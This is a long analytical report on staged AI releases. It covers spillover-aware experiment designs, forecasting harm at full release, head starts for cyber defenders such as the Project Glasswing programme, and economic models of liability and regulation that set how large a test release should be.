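In the 1 percent stage, 100,000 users gain 100,000 units and 120 victims lose 12,000, a net gain of 88,000. Scaling up predicts a gain of 8.8 million units at full release. The actual result is a gain of 10 million and a loss of 21 million, or −11 million in total. For a release to a share p, the net effect in millions of units is:

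9p − 20p²

The welfare gain is largest at p = 22.5 percent, at about 1 million units, and becomes a loss above 45 percent. A partial release is therefore best even though the company knows every number and welfare is linear. Without interference, those conditions always led to releasing to everyone or nobody. However, the limit works only if it covers all similar systems. If rivals supply the other users with equally capable assistants, the fraud teams are overwhelmed anyway.

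A harm budget fails if the company estimates harm at the next stage from the rate at the last one. A budget of 330,000 units allows 3,300 victims. At the rate seen in the 1 percent stage, the company would expect to reach that limit at 27.5 percent of users. But the rate rises as more people have the system, so releasing to 27.5 percent would produce about 17,900 victims, more than five times the budget.

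The minimax regret formula also goes wrong, because it uses only the values at full release. Suppose the company knows the first coefficient but only that the second lies between 0 and 200. A full release would change welfare by between −11 million and +9 million units, and the formula gives a share of 9/20, or 45 percent. In the worst case, a release to 45 percent breaks even, so the formula overstates the damage a partial release can do.

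The correct calculation compares each share δ with the best share in each case. The regret, in millions of units, is 9(1 − δ) in the best case and 1.01 − 9δ + 20δ² in the worst. The two are equal at the correct share, about 63 percent. This is larger than the formula's share because the harm grows slowly at first. When most of the harm occurs at small shares, the formula's share is too large.

Harms that need only one user are the extreme case. In the attack example, cutting the release from 10 million random users to 2 million loses 80 percent of the benefits but leaves the chance of an attack close to 100 percent. To reduce that chance substantially, the company has to make the attack harder, choose its users, or not release the system.

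Manski ends his 2009 paper with climate policy, a case in which splitting the population cannot contain the damage. In his x-pox example, a wrong treatment killed only the half of the population that took it, but every emitter affects the whole planet's climate because, as he puts it, "we inhabit one Earth". Governments that don't know exactly how emissions affect the climate could apply strict rules to some firms and households and loose rules to others. The strict rules would reduce total emissions, but they would neither protect the emitters who followed them nor show what would happen if everyone followed the same rules.

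An assistant that fills the web with unreliable text is closer to the climate case than to x-pox. Keeping 80 percent of users on the old assistant would reduce the amount of such text, but those users would still read it.

### Knowing only the direction of a spillover

A company may be confident about the direction of the harm curve without knowing its shape. *Vaccine Approvals and Mandates Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2014) covers what a planner can do with only that knowledge. A vaccine directly affects the people who receive it and indirectly affects everyone else by slowing the spread of the disease. A trial can measure the direct effect, but it shows illness only at the trial's vaccination rate, and the planner has to compare different rates.

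Manski assumes only that a higher vaccination rate never makes unprotected people more likely to fall ill. If a share v of people are vaccinated and the vaccine works with probability λ, the social cost is:

p(λv) × (1 − λv) + cv

Here p(λv) is the chance that an unprotected person falls ill, which depends on how many people the vaccine protects. c is the cost of one vaccination as a fraction of the cost of one illness.

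In his example, the vaccine works in 75 percent of people, half the population chooses to have it, and 20 percent of unprotected people fall ill. The planner is deciding whether to make vaccination compulsory. The present cost is 0.2 × 0.625 + 0.5c, or 0.125 + 0.5c. With compulsory vaccination, 25 percent of people remain unprotected, and their chance of illness could be anything from zero to the present 20 percent. The cost is then between c and c + 0.05.

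Compulsory vaccination is at least as good as voluntary vaccination even in the worst case if c is at most 0.15, and worse even in the best case if c is above 0.25, so the planner can often decide without knowing the size of the indirect effect. Between those values, the choice depends on the decision rule. A planner who considers only the worst case leaves vaccination voluntary, while one who uses minimax regret makes it compulsory if c is at most 0.2.

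The same reasoning is much less help to a company that wants to expand when the spillover is harmful. With a beneficial spillover, more vaccination cannot make things worse for the unprotected, so the present illness rate is an upper bound. If an AI system does more harm per user as more people have it, the rate in an early stage is only a lower bound. In the fraud example, the 5 percent stage shows that a full release would produce at least 20,000 victims. If each fraud caused a loss of more than 500 units, the total would exceed the 10 million units of benefit, which would be enough to reject a full release. No result from the small stage could justify a full release in this way, because knowing that harm per user rises with the number of users doesn't put an upper limit on the harm.

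How sharply harm changes with the number of users can matter as much as whether it rises or falls. *Vaccination Planning Under Uncertainty, With Application to Covid-19* (Manski, 2021) uses a simple model with a sharp herd immunity threshold, at which infection stops spreading. Suppose the threshold is 70 percent, nobody is immune at first, and the vaccine always prevents both illness and transmission. If 10 percent of people are vaccinated, 60 percent fall ill before the disease stops spreading. Each further percentage point of vaccination prevents one percentage point of illness until the vaccination rate reaches 70 percent, and none after that. Data from low vaccination rates would lie on a straight line, and nobody could tell from them where the line ends.

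The Covid-19 analysis also allows for uncertainty about side effects, how many people are still susceptible, and how well the vaccine prevents illness and transmission. With so many unknowns there is no simple formula, so Manski computes the choices numerically. *Vaccination with Unknown Indirect Effects* (Manski, 2025) extends the minimax regret analysis to populations whose members differ.

### Randomising whole groups

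If spillovers stay within a town, a school or a firm, an experimenter can assign whole groups instead of individuals. Each town that gets the new system is a full release on a small scale, and towns without it are unaffected controls. The experimenter can also give the system to 5 percent of people in some towns, 20 percent in others and everyone in a third set, and directly measure how harm changes with the share of people who have it.

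Manski's 2014 paper cites a flu vaccine trial in isolated Hutterite communities in Canada, where the groups were separate. He adds that modern populations rarely divide into such separate groups, and that a randomised trial cannot identify the effects when everyone interacts with everyone else.

Companies therefore build groups that are as separate as possible. Airbnb grouped its listings this way and reduced the bias from interference by 20 percent or more, according to *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026). A reduction of that size could leave most of the bias, and a simple comparison of the groups is still misleading if effects spill over between them.

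*SERP Interference Network and Its Applications in Search Advertising* (2025) offers a better check, because the company later fully released the change it had tested. The researchers grouped products that tend to appear together in search results, then randomly assigned whole groups to a new way of bidding for adverts. The improvement in the test was consistent with the improvement after the full rollout. This is only one success, and the company could see which products competed, although its data covered only the auctions it had won.

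Group designs need many more people than designs that sample individuals. Suppose the company in the running example has 50,000 users in each of 200 towns, and one thousandth of the variation in outcomes is due to differences between towns. Giving the new assistant to everyone in 20 towns involves 1 million users but provides only about as much information as a random sample of 19,600. It also exposes whole towns, including residents who never agreed to take part.

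Companies that launch country by country could use a related method. *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers* (2026) studies US community health centres, which opened in different counties at different times. People can travel to a centre in the next county, so the researchers used a comparison group of only those counties that never had a centre and were more than 75 miles from any county that did. They estimated that the centres reduced deaths, and found a spillover from other counties' centres even in counties that had their own. The centres were not placed at random, so the result depends on the assumption that death rates would have followed similar trends across counties without them. An AI company would also have to find places that its product does not reach, which is harder when the product is online.

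### Comparing the stages of a rollout

In a rollout, the changing percentage is itself informative. Without interference, the average difference between people with and without a new feature should stay about the same as the percentage grows. Han and colleagues turn this into a formal test:

1. The company takes people who had the feature in both of two stages and pairs each with a similar person who had it in neither.
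2. It calculates the difference in outcomes within each pair at each stage, and then how much the average difference changed.
3. It randomly swaps the two stages for some pairs and recalculates the change, and repeats this many times.
4. If the real change is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, the company concludes that there is interference.

The test assumes that outside events, such as a holiday, affect both groups equally, and that the effects of one stage do not carry over into the next. The second assumption is doubtful for many AI harms. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a language model's replies change what users later ask, so one exchange affects the next. A habit of relying on an assistant would also carry over, over a period of months.

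LinkedIn runs the test after the 25 percent stage. For its advertising market, it also has a more accurate experiment that splits the market in two, but that experiment can handle only one feature at a time, and teams wait weeks for a turn. The test shows which features most need the more accurate experiment.

In the job example, the test would probably work, because the difference falls from 9.9 points to 8.0 between the 1 and 25 percent stages. It would fail in the fraud example, because the difference is zero at both stages, and the company would see no sign of interference while the number of victims rose.

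Han and colleagues also offer a test that needs neither assumption. It uses only people whose own access did not change, and checks whether their outcomes varied with how many of their friends or competitors gained access. A wrong guess about who affects whom does not cause false alarms, but it makes real interference harder to detect. The test cannot detect a harm that reaches everyone equally, because nobody is more exposed than anyone else.

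A company that detects interference still does not know how large it will be at full release. *Modeling Interference Using Experiment Roll-out* (Boyarsky, Namkoong and Pouget-Abadie, 2023) proposes a way to choose between models that predict its size. The company fits each model to all the stages except one, predicts the results of the stage left out, and repeats this for every stage. It then uses the model with the smallest average error.

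In simulations with 1,000 participants, this method chose the wrong model 13 percent of the time when the share of participants with the feature rose to 50 percent in five equal steps. When the share was 50 percent in all five periods, the error rate was 81 percent, so most of the information came from changing the share. But when outcomes also varied over time and between individuals for other reasons, the method was wrong 20 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for an ordinary method that pooled all the stages.

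Boyarsky and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods they tried could detect interference that begins only above 50 percent, because their rollouts stop there.

### Extrapolating to full release

The calculation that recovered the fraud curve from two stages is a simple case of a general method. *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) shows that the method needs no information about who affects whom. The company chooses participants at random, averages the outcome over the whole population at each stage, including people without the system, and fits a polynomial to the averages. The method can count harm that falls on both users and non-users because it does not compare the two groups.

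The key assumption is about how people's effects combine. If each contact who gets the system adds a fixed amount to a person's harm, average harm is a straight line in p. If pairs of contacts can also have a joint effect, it is a quadratic, and if groups of up to β people can, it is a polynomial of degree β. Cortez and colleagues give the example of an online room for up to five people, where β would be 5. The company needs β + 1 measurements, one of which it can take before the release begins.

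The fraud example has β = 2 and measurements at 0, 1 and 5 percent. With no extra fraud at 0 percent, the forecast for full release is:

495 × H(5%) − 2,375 × H(1%)

This gives 495 − 285 = 210, as it should. The multipliers are large, so small mistakes change the forecast a lot. If the company missed 10 of the 120 victims in the first stage, its forecast would rise from 210,000 to about 234,000.

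When the stages are evenly spaced up to a largest share p, the typical error grows roughly in proportion to (β/p)^β, where β is the degree of the fitted polynomial. For a largest stage of 5 percent, this factor is 20 for a straight line, 1,600 for a quadratic and 216,000 for a cubic. Raising the largest stage to 50 percent reduces the factor for a quadratic to 16. The method is least precise in the small first stages, when a cautious company most needs a forecast. A lower degree gives a more stable forecast but will be wrong if larger groups affect harm.

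The method also generally excludes harms with a threshold and harms that level off, because these can depend on all of a person's contacts at once. Cortez and colleagues tested it only on simulated data without measurement noise, and assumed that nothing else changed between stages. Real fraud rates change from month to month for many reasons. If the company blamed even 1,000 unrelated cases on the 5 percent stage, the forecast would rise by 495,000.

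Researchers have since tried to make such forecasts more practical. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (2024) adds group assignment. The method does not require knowledge of the network, but partial knowledge may improve the estimate. In *Validating Causal Message Passing Against Network-Aware Methods on Real Experiments*, Tan, Shirani and colleagues (2026) test a different approach. It estimates from the data how average outcomes in one period depend on outcomes in the previous period and on the current share of people with the feature, then uses that relationship to predict, period by period, what would happen if everyone had the feature.

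They applied it to two real experiments, with about 7,000 and 4,000 participants, in a service that they compare to ride-hailing. The estimates had the same direction as those from a method that used full data on who interacted with whom, and the two methods also agreed on statistical significance for the main measure. That is encouraging, but the benchmark was another estimate rather than the result of a full release. The approach also assumes that spillovers follow the same rules throughout. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) warns that the nature of interference may change over time, as it would if scammers learned new uses for an assistant during the rollout.

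### Which AI harms these designs can reach

The designs work best for harms that are frequent, measurable and confined to distinct places or groups. A company could randomise towns to study effects on local job markets, or schools to study whether pupils learn less when their classmates use an assistant. The effect of synthetic text on readers would be much harder to study, because people everywhere read the same websites.

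| Harm | Most suitable design | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding in local markets | Randomise towns | People compete across towns |
| Effects among colleagues or pupils | Randomise firms or schools | Friends and family outside the group |
| Scams and synthetic content | Randomise countries or languages, or extrapolate total harm | Few separate groups, and rivals' systems add to the harm |
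| Spread from one assistant to another | Compare stages and trace each case | The threshold may lie above the largest stage |
| Failure of all copies at once | None of these | Every user fails on the same day |
| Attack by a single user | None of these | One case may already be a disaster |

The company can learn more about shared failures from deliberate tests, such as switching the assistant off for an hour to see whether customers have a working alternative. The risk of an attack by one user depends mainly on who gets access and what they can do with it.

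A company can sometimes predict a threshold by measuring the process that causes the harm instead of the harm itself. In the email example, a 1 percent stage would produce almost no outbreaks, but the company could measure how many other copies of the new assistant each affected copy reached. An average of 0.1 at a 1 percent release implies an average of 1 at 10 percent, the threshold above which outbreaks can keep growing. The company would then know to repair the flaw before the next stage.

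## When should defenders get access first?

A percentage rollout limits harm well when each extra user adds a little risk. It is a poor safeguard against deliberate misuse, because a small random group can still contain an attacker, and one may be enough. If a share q of all users are malicious, the chance that a random group of n users contains at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

With one malicious user in 100,000 and a random group of 100,000, that is about 63 percent.

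Selecting the users lowers q instead of n. If vetting keeps out 99 percent of malicious applicants, q falls to about 1 in 10 million, and a group of 100,000 has a 1 percent chance of containing an attacker. Vetting also lets a developer allow requests it would otherwise have to refuse. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) points out that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why.

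A random sample of users also includes few of the people who can repair software. A release to 1 percent of users would reach, on average, 1 percent of the engineers who maintain browsers or banking systems. Giving selected users access first can reach most of these engineers before attackers have the model, although vetted users reveal little about how the public would misuse it.

### Why equal access can favour attackers

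A defender has to find every flaw, because an attacker can use any that remain unfixed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes earlier work by Garfinkel and Dafoe on what happens when both sides invest more. Increases tend to help the attacker when investment is low, but they help the defender once it is high, because a system that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws.

Defenders also have more to do than attackers once they find a flaw. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model this as a race in weekly rounds. The defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it, publish it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker only has to find the flaw and work out how to use it.

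In the estimates for Claude Mythos Preview, an attacker is ready after about 7 weeks on average, the defender publishes a repair after about 10, and users take another 9 to install it everywhere. An attacker who has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, needs about 12 weeks, so the defender can usually publish first.

When both sides in the model moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became about a quarter more frequent, but defenders' losses hardly changed. Giving defenders Mythos Preview 24 weeks before attackers made attacks about a fifth less frequent than they were under a simultaneous release.

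The 24-week figure is rough because it depends on the researchers' assumptions. The best head start was 12 weeks when they modeled one flaw instead of two, and they had to assume the size of the loss from delay. The estimates of how quickly attackers and defenders work came from a language model playing five experts. A head start remained the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of simulations that varied those estimates, but every simulation assumed that attackers could not get the new AI model early.

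### How liability affects the use of a head start

Defenders may not make full use of a head start. If a bank's customers bear part of the loss from a breach, the bank has too little reason to look for flaws. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, studies how to combine early access with liability, meaning the bank's obligation to pay for harm. The model works as follows:

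1. Policymakers choose how long the bank has the AI model before the attacker can use it, and how much of the harm from a breach the bank must pay for.
2. During the head start, the bank searches its software for unknown flaws and repairs those it finds.
3. The attacker then starts searching for the same flaws and needs to find only one to cause a breach.

A bank that faces greater liability searches harder for flaws. The attacker expects this and hurries, because a flaw becomes useless once the bank repairs it. The extra spending on defence can therefore exceed the harm it prevents.

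Suppose a breach would cost $100 million, and a bank with full liability would spend $4 million more on its search than one with half liability. If the attacker kept the same pace, the extra search would cut the chance of a breach from 20 to 14 percent, a reduction worth $6 million. If the attacker hurried, the chance would fall only to 17 percent, a reduction worth $3 million. Half liability would then be the better rule, because the extra search would cost more than it saved. Under full liability the bank would still spend the money, since cutting back on its own would not slow the attacker.

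During the head start, the bank can respond to liability while the attacker still lacks access. Gans therefore finds that liability should stay the same or rise as the head start lengthens, and that full liability is best if the head start is long enough. But delay also keeps the model from everyone else, so a shorter head start with partial liability can be better. The best policy may be to withhold the model, stage access or release it at once, depending on the costs and benefits.

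If AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, staged access becomes the best policy in more circumstances, but the best head start does not necessarily get longer. These results apply when the bank's initial exposure is small enough.

Governments have not yet settled the rules that such a policy would adjust. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls on the US government to clarify liability law for cybersecurity and AI.

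### Can defenders act in time?

A head start works only if defenders put protection in place before attackers obtain an equally useful model and before the public release. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for the chance of this:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here τ is the length of the head start in years. On average, defenders take 1/μ years to put protection in place and attackers take 1/λ years to get a substitute. The first factor is the chance that defenders finish before attackers if the head start never ends. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes within τ years. The formula assumes that each side's chance of finishing in the next week stays constant until it finishes.

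In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average, attackers need three months, and the head start lasts a year. The chance of success is about 11 percent, and even an unlimited head start would hardly raise it. The table uses the same formula for attackers who need six months on average.

| Average time defenders need | Chance of success with a 3-month head start | Chance of success with a 1-year head start |
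|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 83% | 86% |
| 3 months | 52% | 67% |
| 2 years | 9% | 18% |

If defenders need three months to test and install repairs, helping them finish in one month is more useful than quadrupling their head start. A developer may therefore achieve more by paying for engineers to do this work than by postponing the public release. Commey suggests tying the head start to milestones, such as tested repairs and coverage of widely used open-source software.

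Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview, provides some evidence on how fast defenders work. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 firms in the programme with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from its models. The firms with access disclosed about 120 percent more flaws, or about 36 more per firm each month, than they would have if their disclosures had followed the Chinese firms' trend. The firms with access also took no longer than before to fix flaws that outsiders reported through one large disclosure programme.

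Anthropic did not choose the Glasswing firms at random, and Chinese firms disclose flaws under different rules. When Mosk compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China instead, the increase was about 40 percent. That comparison covers only the first two months after the launch.

The extra disclosures did not visibly help attackers. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share of flaws exploited fell, mainly because the firms disclosed more flaws in total. Mosk's data rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction, so nobody yet knows whether the head start prevented any attacks.

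The firms have also disclosed only some of the flaws they found. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. At that pace, disclosing the 10,000 serious flaws that partners found in Glasswing's first weeks would take almost two years. American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model* reported that over 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired in April.

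### Leaks and rival systems

Each new partner can protect more software but could also leak access. If each has a 0.1 percent chance of letting an attacker in, a programme with 50 partners has a 5 percent chance of at least one leak, and one with 200 partners has an 18 percent chance. Attackers may also steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or train their own model on the restricted model's answers.

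A head start also loses its value once another developer releases an equally capable system. Mythos Preview had a large lead when Glasswing began. Mosk reports that it scored 57.2 on a US government test of how many attack goals a model achieves, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June.

Such gaps may not last long. Commey cites a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In the institute's 2025 tests, the lag was six to ten months. If defenders need two years to work through their findings, attackers could have a comparable model long before the two years are up.

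### Protecting people outside the programme

Most people who depend on the software will never be partners, so they benefit only if the repairs reach them. Mosk found that the delivery of repairs worked well for Linux, the open-source operating system. The teams that distribute it had no access to Mythos Preview, but they passed on repairs for the Glasswing firms' flaws in a median of one day, as quickly as before.

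Firms outside Glasswing may also have benefited indirectly. After the launch, independent researchers who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. Some of the decline may have begun before the launch, but the researchers seem to have moved to code where they did not have to compete with the new model.

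A repair protects only the users who install it, and Mosk's data do not show when they did. Publishing a repair can also help attackers identify the flaw, which leaves people who update slowly more exposed. A hospital with old software and no security team may therefore gain little from a programme that gives large technology firms access first.

The R Street Institute, a US think tank, notes that Glasswing heavily favoured large and well-known companies. Lawfare argues that neither Anthropic's access for a small group nor OpenAI's broader, tiered access came with a concrete plan for using that access to protect the organisations that most need protection. A developer could partly address this by requiring partners to share fixes and by paying for help installing them.

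### The case against delaying public access

The simplest objection is that people lose the system's benefits while they wait. In the best case of the running example, whose numbers are illustrative, delaying the new assistant by three months for all 10 million users loses 2.5 million units of benefit. If an attack would do 100 million units of harm, the head start would have to reduce the attack's probability by at least 2.5 percentage points to justify the delay. The company can lose less benefit by delaying only the dangerous functions, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. If those functions provide 5 percent of the benefit, reducing the attack's probability by 0.125 percentage points is enough.

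Restrictions can also delay defenders more than attackers. In Help Net Security's interview *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, a security practitioner argues that defenders are short of time, people and tools, while attackers have more options. Hugging Face ran into restrictions when it investigated the July 2026 attack on its systems. According to Commey, commercial models refused to analyse the evidence because it contained real attack material, so the company used GLM-5.2 on its own computers.

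Whether this objection succeeds depends on which attackers the restriction is meant to stop. In Commey's illustrative baseline, well-funded attackers take about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute, and ordinary defenders take 1.43. After a year of restriction, 39 percent of those attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would still lack one, so a public release at that point would help a larger share of the defenders than of the well-funded attackers. But it would also give the model to almost all the attackers who have little money or skill and no other way to get one.

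Commey compared four policies for a model whose weights the developer could publish, under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate publication with safeguards was best in 44 percent of them, a head start followed by publication in 31 percent, permanent control in 18 percent and publication with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. These figures are not probabilities. When Commey widened the range of assumptions, permanent control was best in 32 percent.

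In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe argues that AI has not so far produced a surge in successful attacks and could finally give defenders the advantage. The lack of a surge is evidence against the most alarming forecasts. It is weaker evidence for releasing the most capable models at once, because developers had kept some of those models from most attackers.

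Another objection is that restricted access concentrates power in a few companies and US agencies. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) makes this argument and warns that officials could use safety reviews to punish companies they dislike. It also argues that restrictions divert money and attention from repairing software, and points out that the US government proposed cutting its cybersecurity agency's budget by $700 million for 2027.

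The proposed cut shows that resilience may be short of money, but not that restricted access is the cause. A head start can also support repairs if the developer pays for them during that time. The Stimson Center itself accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Its concern about power is harder to answer, because a company that chooses its own partners and sets no end date can keep the restriction for as long as it likes. Published selection criteria and a fixed expiry date would make that more difficult.

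The blog post *Beware delaying public deployment* makes a different argument about power, which is that a developer can keep using a model internally to build its successor while the public waits. This widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else knows about, so outsiders have less chance to notice a dangerous model or respond to it. Giving selected researchers and officials access would help, but the post argues that the public would understand less than it would after a full release. It tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

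The post's author concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term once a model poses a real risk of catastrophe, and that public release can speed up rivals' AI research, which may be its biggest drawback. The author considered the catastrophic risk from models like Mythos quite low, but was writing before OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities as "Critical".

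## Will developers choose the right release size themselves?

A developer earns the revenue from a wider release but usually bears only part of the harm, so it may release more widely than is best for society. It may also sincerely believe that its system is safer than outsiders think. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) combines these two problems in an economic model where developers test risky systems on too many people, and taxes on harm do not fully correct this.

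### A model of the first stage

The model has two periods, a short run and a long run, and one developer that sells an AI system to a population of N people. Each user benefits from the system but causes some harm to everyone else, for example by spreading false information. Total harm therefore rises with the number of users, but nobody knows how much harm each user causes.

In the first period, the developer can release the system to everyone or only to a test group of μ₁ people. If the test produces information, the developer uses it in the second period to choose between a full release and withdrawal.

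A larger group is more likely to produce information, and a group of κ or more people always does. A smaller group of size μ₁ does so with probability (μ₁/κ)^α, where α is between 0 and 1. When α is close to 0, even a tiny group will probably produce information. When α is close to 1, the probability grows almost in proportion to the group's size.

A decision-maker who expects the system to do more good than harm releases it to everyone immediately. Otherwise, the best size for the test group is:

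μ₁ = min{[αΛN/κ]^(1/(1 − α)), 1} × κ

Λ is the ratio of the benefit of a test's information to the expected net loss from each person in the test. The benefit is the expected gain per person from a later release that goes ahead only if the test results are good. Λ also includes a weight for how much the long run matters compared with the short run.

N appears in the formula because the whole population can benefit from the test's results. The exponent 1/(1 − α) comes from adding people to the test until the loss from adding one more equals the value of the extra chance of learning. The minimum caps the group at κ because people beyond that number would add no information.

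Suppose α is 0.5, N is 10 million and κ is 1 million. If Λ is 0.1, the expression in square brackets is 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.5. Its square is 0.25, so the test group has 250,000 people and a 50 percent chance of producing information. If Λ is 0.05, the group has 62,500 people and a 25 percent chance.

The running example, whose numbers are also illustrative, can produce both values of Λ. The new assistant changes welfare by +1 unit per user in the best case and −4 in the worst. Suppose the two periods count equally and a successful test reveals which case is true. Then Λ = p/(4 − 5p), where p is the chance of the best case. Λ is 0.1 for someone who puts p at about 27 percent and 0.05 for someone who puts it at 16 percent. This difference of 11 percentage points changes the size of the test by a factor of four.

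### Why the developer's test is too large

The developer's Λ is larger than society's partly because the developer ignores harm to other people, so it counts less harm from each test user. In the model, society counts the harm to all N people, while the developer counts at most the harm it suffers itself. If the population is 10 million and the developer and society hold the same beliefs, the developer would release to everyone at a level of expected harm up to 10 million times higher than society would accept. A developer that suffered none of the harm would never run a test, and would release the system to everyone as long as people were willing to pay for it.

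Optimism makes the developer's Λ even higher, because an optimistic developer expects each test user to cause less harm and the results to justify a full release more often. Guerreiro and colleagues assume this optimism instead of measuring it, but it is plausible, since people who think a system is too dangerous are less likely to build it.

Users restrain the developer to some extent, because they pay less for a system they expect to harm them. This restraint disappears if users overlook the harm, as they might with a gradual loss of skills. The developer can then charge more and has even less reason to start with a test.

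Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, as an example of the voluntary testing in their model. The project shows that a company may hold back a system it considers dangerous. However, Anthropic's main stated aim was to give defenders a head start, and the case does not show whether 50 organisations was the right number.

Real companies face lawsuits and damage to their reputations, so they bear more of the harm than the least exposed developer in the model. But the model has only one seller, so it leaves out the fear of losing customers to a rival that releases first.

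### Why taxes on harm fall short

Economists' usual remedy is to charge a company for the harm it does to others. In this model, if the developer and the regulator have the same beliefs, a tax equal to the actual harm leads the developer to choose the same test and the same release as society would.

The tax fails when the company and the regulator disagree about the risk. Suppose the company in the running example puts the chance of the best case at 27 percent and the regulator puts it at 16 percent. Because the company expects a smaller tax bill than the regulator does, it would test the assistant on 250,000 people even if it had to pay for all the harm. The regulator would want it tested on 62,500.

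The regulator could instead charge in advance, using its own estimate of the harm. The company would then pay the right amount for each test user, but it would still expect good results more often than the regulator does, so it would choose a test of about 174,000 people. To correct this, the regulator would have to add a charge for the company's optimism, which it cannot observe. If the regulator asked the company how optimistic it was, the company could lower its tax by pretending to be pessimistic. A single tax rate for all developers would be too high for some and too low for others.

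Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour a required test followed by approval. The regulator limits the test group to the size it considers best given its beliefs, then uses the results to allow a full release or order a withdrawal. Developers who are more optimistic than the regulator would prefer a larger group, so they test at the limit, and the regulator does not need to know what they believe. The limit also works when a disaster would cost more than the developer could pay.

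The model measures welfare using the regulator's beliefs, so this policy is best if those beliefs are right. If the company's 27 percent were the better estimate, limiting the test to 62,500 people would halve the chance of learning whether the assistant is good. The regulator and the developer must also see the same results, and the test must be informative about people outside it, which a test on hand-picked partners may not be.

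A test is useful only if the developer can still withdraw the system. If the developer cannot withdraw it, as with published weights, the best policy in the model is to allow the release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, and otherwise to forbid it.

### A limit that moves with the evidence

A developer often knows more about its system than the regulator does. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024, revised November 2025) models a firm that learns more than the regulator as it expands, is willing to take more risk, and cannot reverse an expansion. The regulator does not know what the firm will learn or how much risk it will accept, so it looks for the rule with the best guaranteed result.

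They recommend an adaptive sandbox, in which the firm can expand without extra taxes up to a limit but cannot go beyond it. The regulator sets the limit at the point where it would stop if it controlled the release and had only its own evidence, and moves the limit as that evidence changes.

Below the limit, the regulator can leave the decision to the firm. A firm that accepts more risk than the regulator will stop only on evidence that would have made the regulator stop too. When a firm wants to go past the limit, the regulator can't easily tell whether it has strong evidence of safety or just enough to meet its own lower standard.

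Under the second possibility, which Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, each stage without signs of danger makes the company just confident enough to start the next one. In the illustration of this below, a company and a regulator both begin 80 percent confident that a system is safe. The company checks for signs of danger before each expansion and stops if it finds any.

| Share of users | Confidence the company requires | Confidence the regulator requires | Dangerous systems that get this far |
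|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| 10% | 85% | 90% | 71% |
| 50% | 90% | 95% | 44% |
| 100% | 95% | 99% | 21% |

If the company learned nothing, it would stop at 1 percent of users. Because it learns a little, every safe system reaches everyone, which is a real benefit, but a dangerous system reaches 36 percent of users on average. By the regulator's standard, the evidence never justifies going beyond 1 percent, so learning a little can make the outcome worse.

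Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, for a broad class of rules without a hard limit, this is the worst way for a firm to learn. They consider the pattern natural when harms are rare and extreme, because each period without a disaster slowly raises confidence. They base this on how such harms occur and offer no data on how AI companies' beliefs change during a release.

Small differences in attitudes to risk can have large effects. In one example with a simple tax, the regulator has a risk aversion of 2 on a standard economic scale. As the technology advances, the regulator's worst-case loss levels off if the firm's risk aversion is 1.6, but grows without limit if it is 1.4. A tax can match the two sides' incentives at the start of a release, but it may become too weak as the firm grows more confident.

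Subsidies below the limit are also a mistake in this model, because they encourage a firm to continue after it has found signs of danger.

A hard limit also holds back a firm that has strong evidence of safety the regulator cannot see. Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that this drawback is small when the regulator learns quickly, as it can in drug trials, where the number of patients grows from one phase to the next. They accept that AI is harder to learn about and suggest that regulators may have to pay for evidence. A regulator that relied on a company's own reports would risk raising the limit whenever the company became more confident.

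### Does learning favour delay or a faster release?

Economists disagree about whether the chance to learn is a reason to slow down. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that it is. They model an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but might cause a disaster.

In the paper's numerical example, the initial chance that the technology will ever cause a disaster is 20 percent. If it will cause one, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology cannot then switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated risk, which falls to about 8 percent after 20 disaster-free years. The best policy is to start with the least dangerous industries and speed up as the risk falls.

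Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the old one. If it improves by 3.8 percent a year, adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster improvement slows adoption because a disaster does more damage when the technology is more capable, while the loss from a short delay is small compared with the future benefits. If the possible damage is small, faster improvement speeds up adoption.

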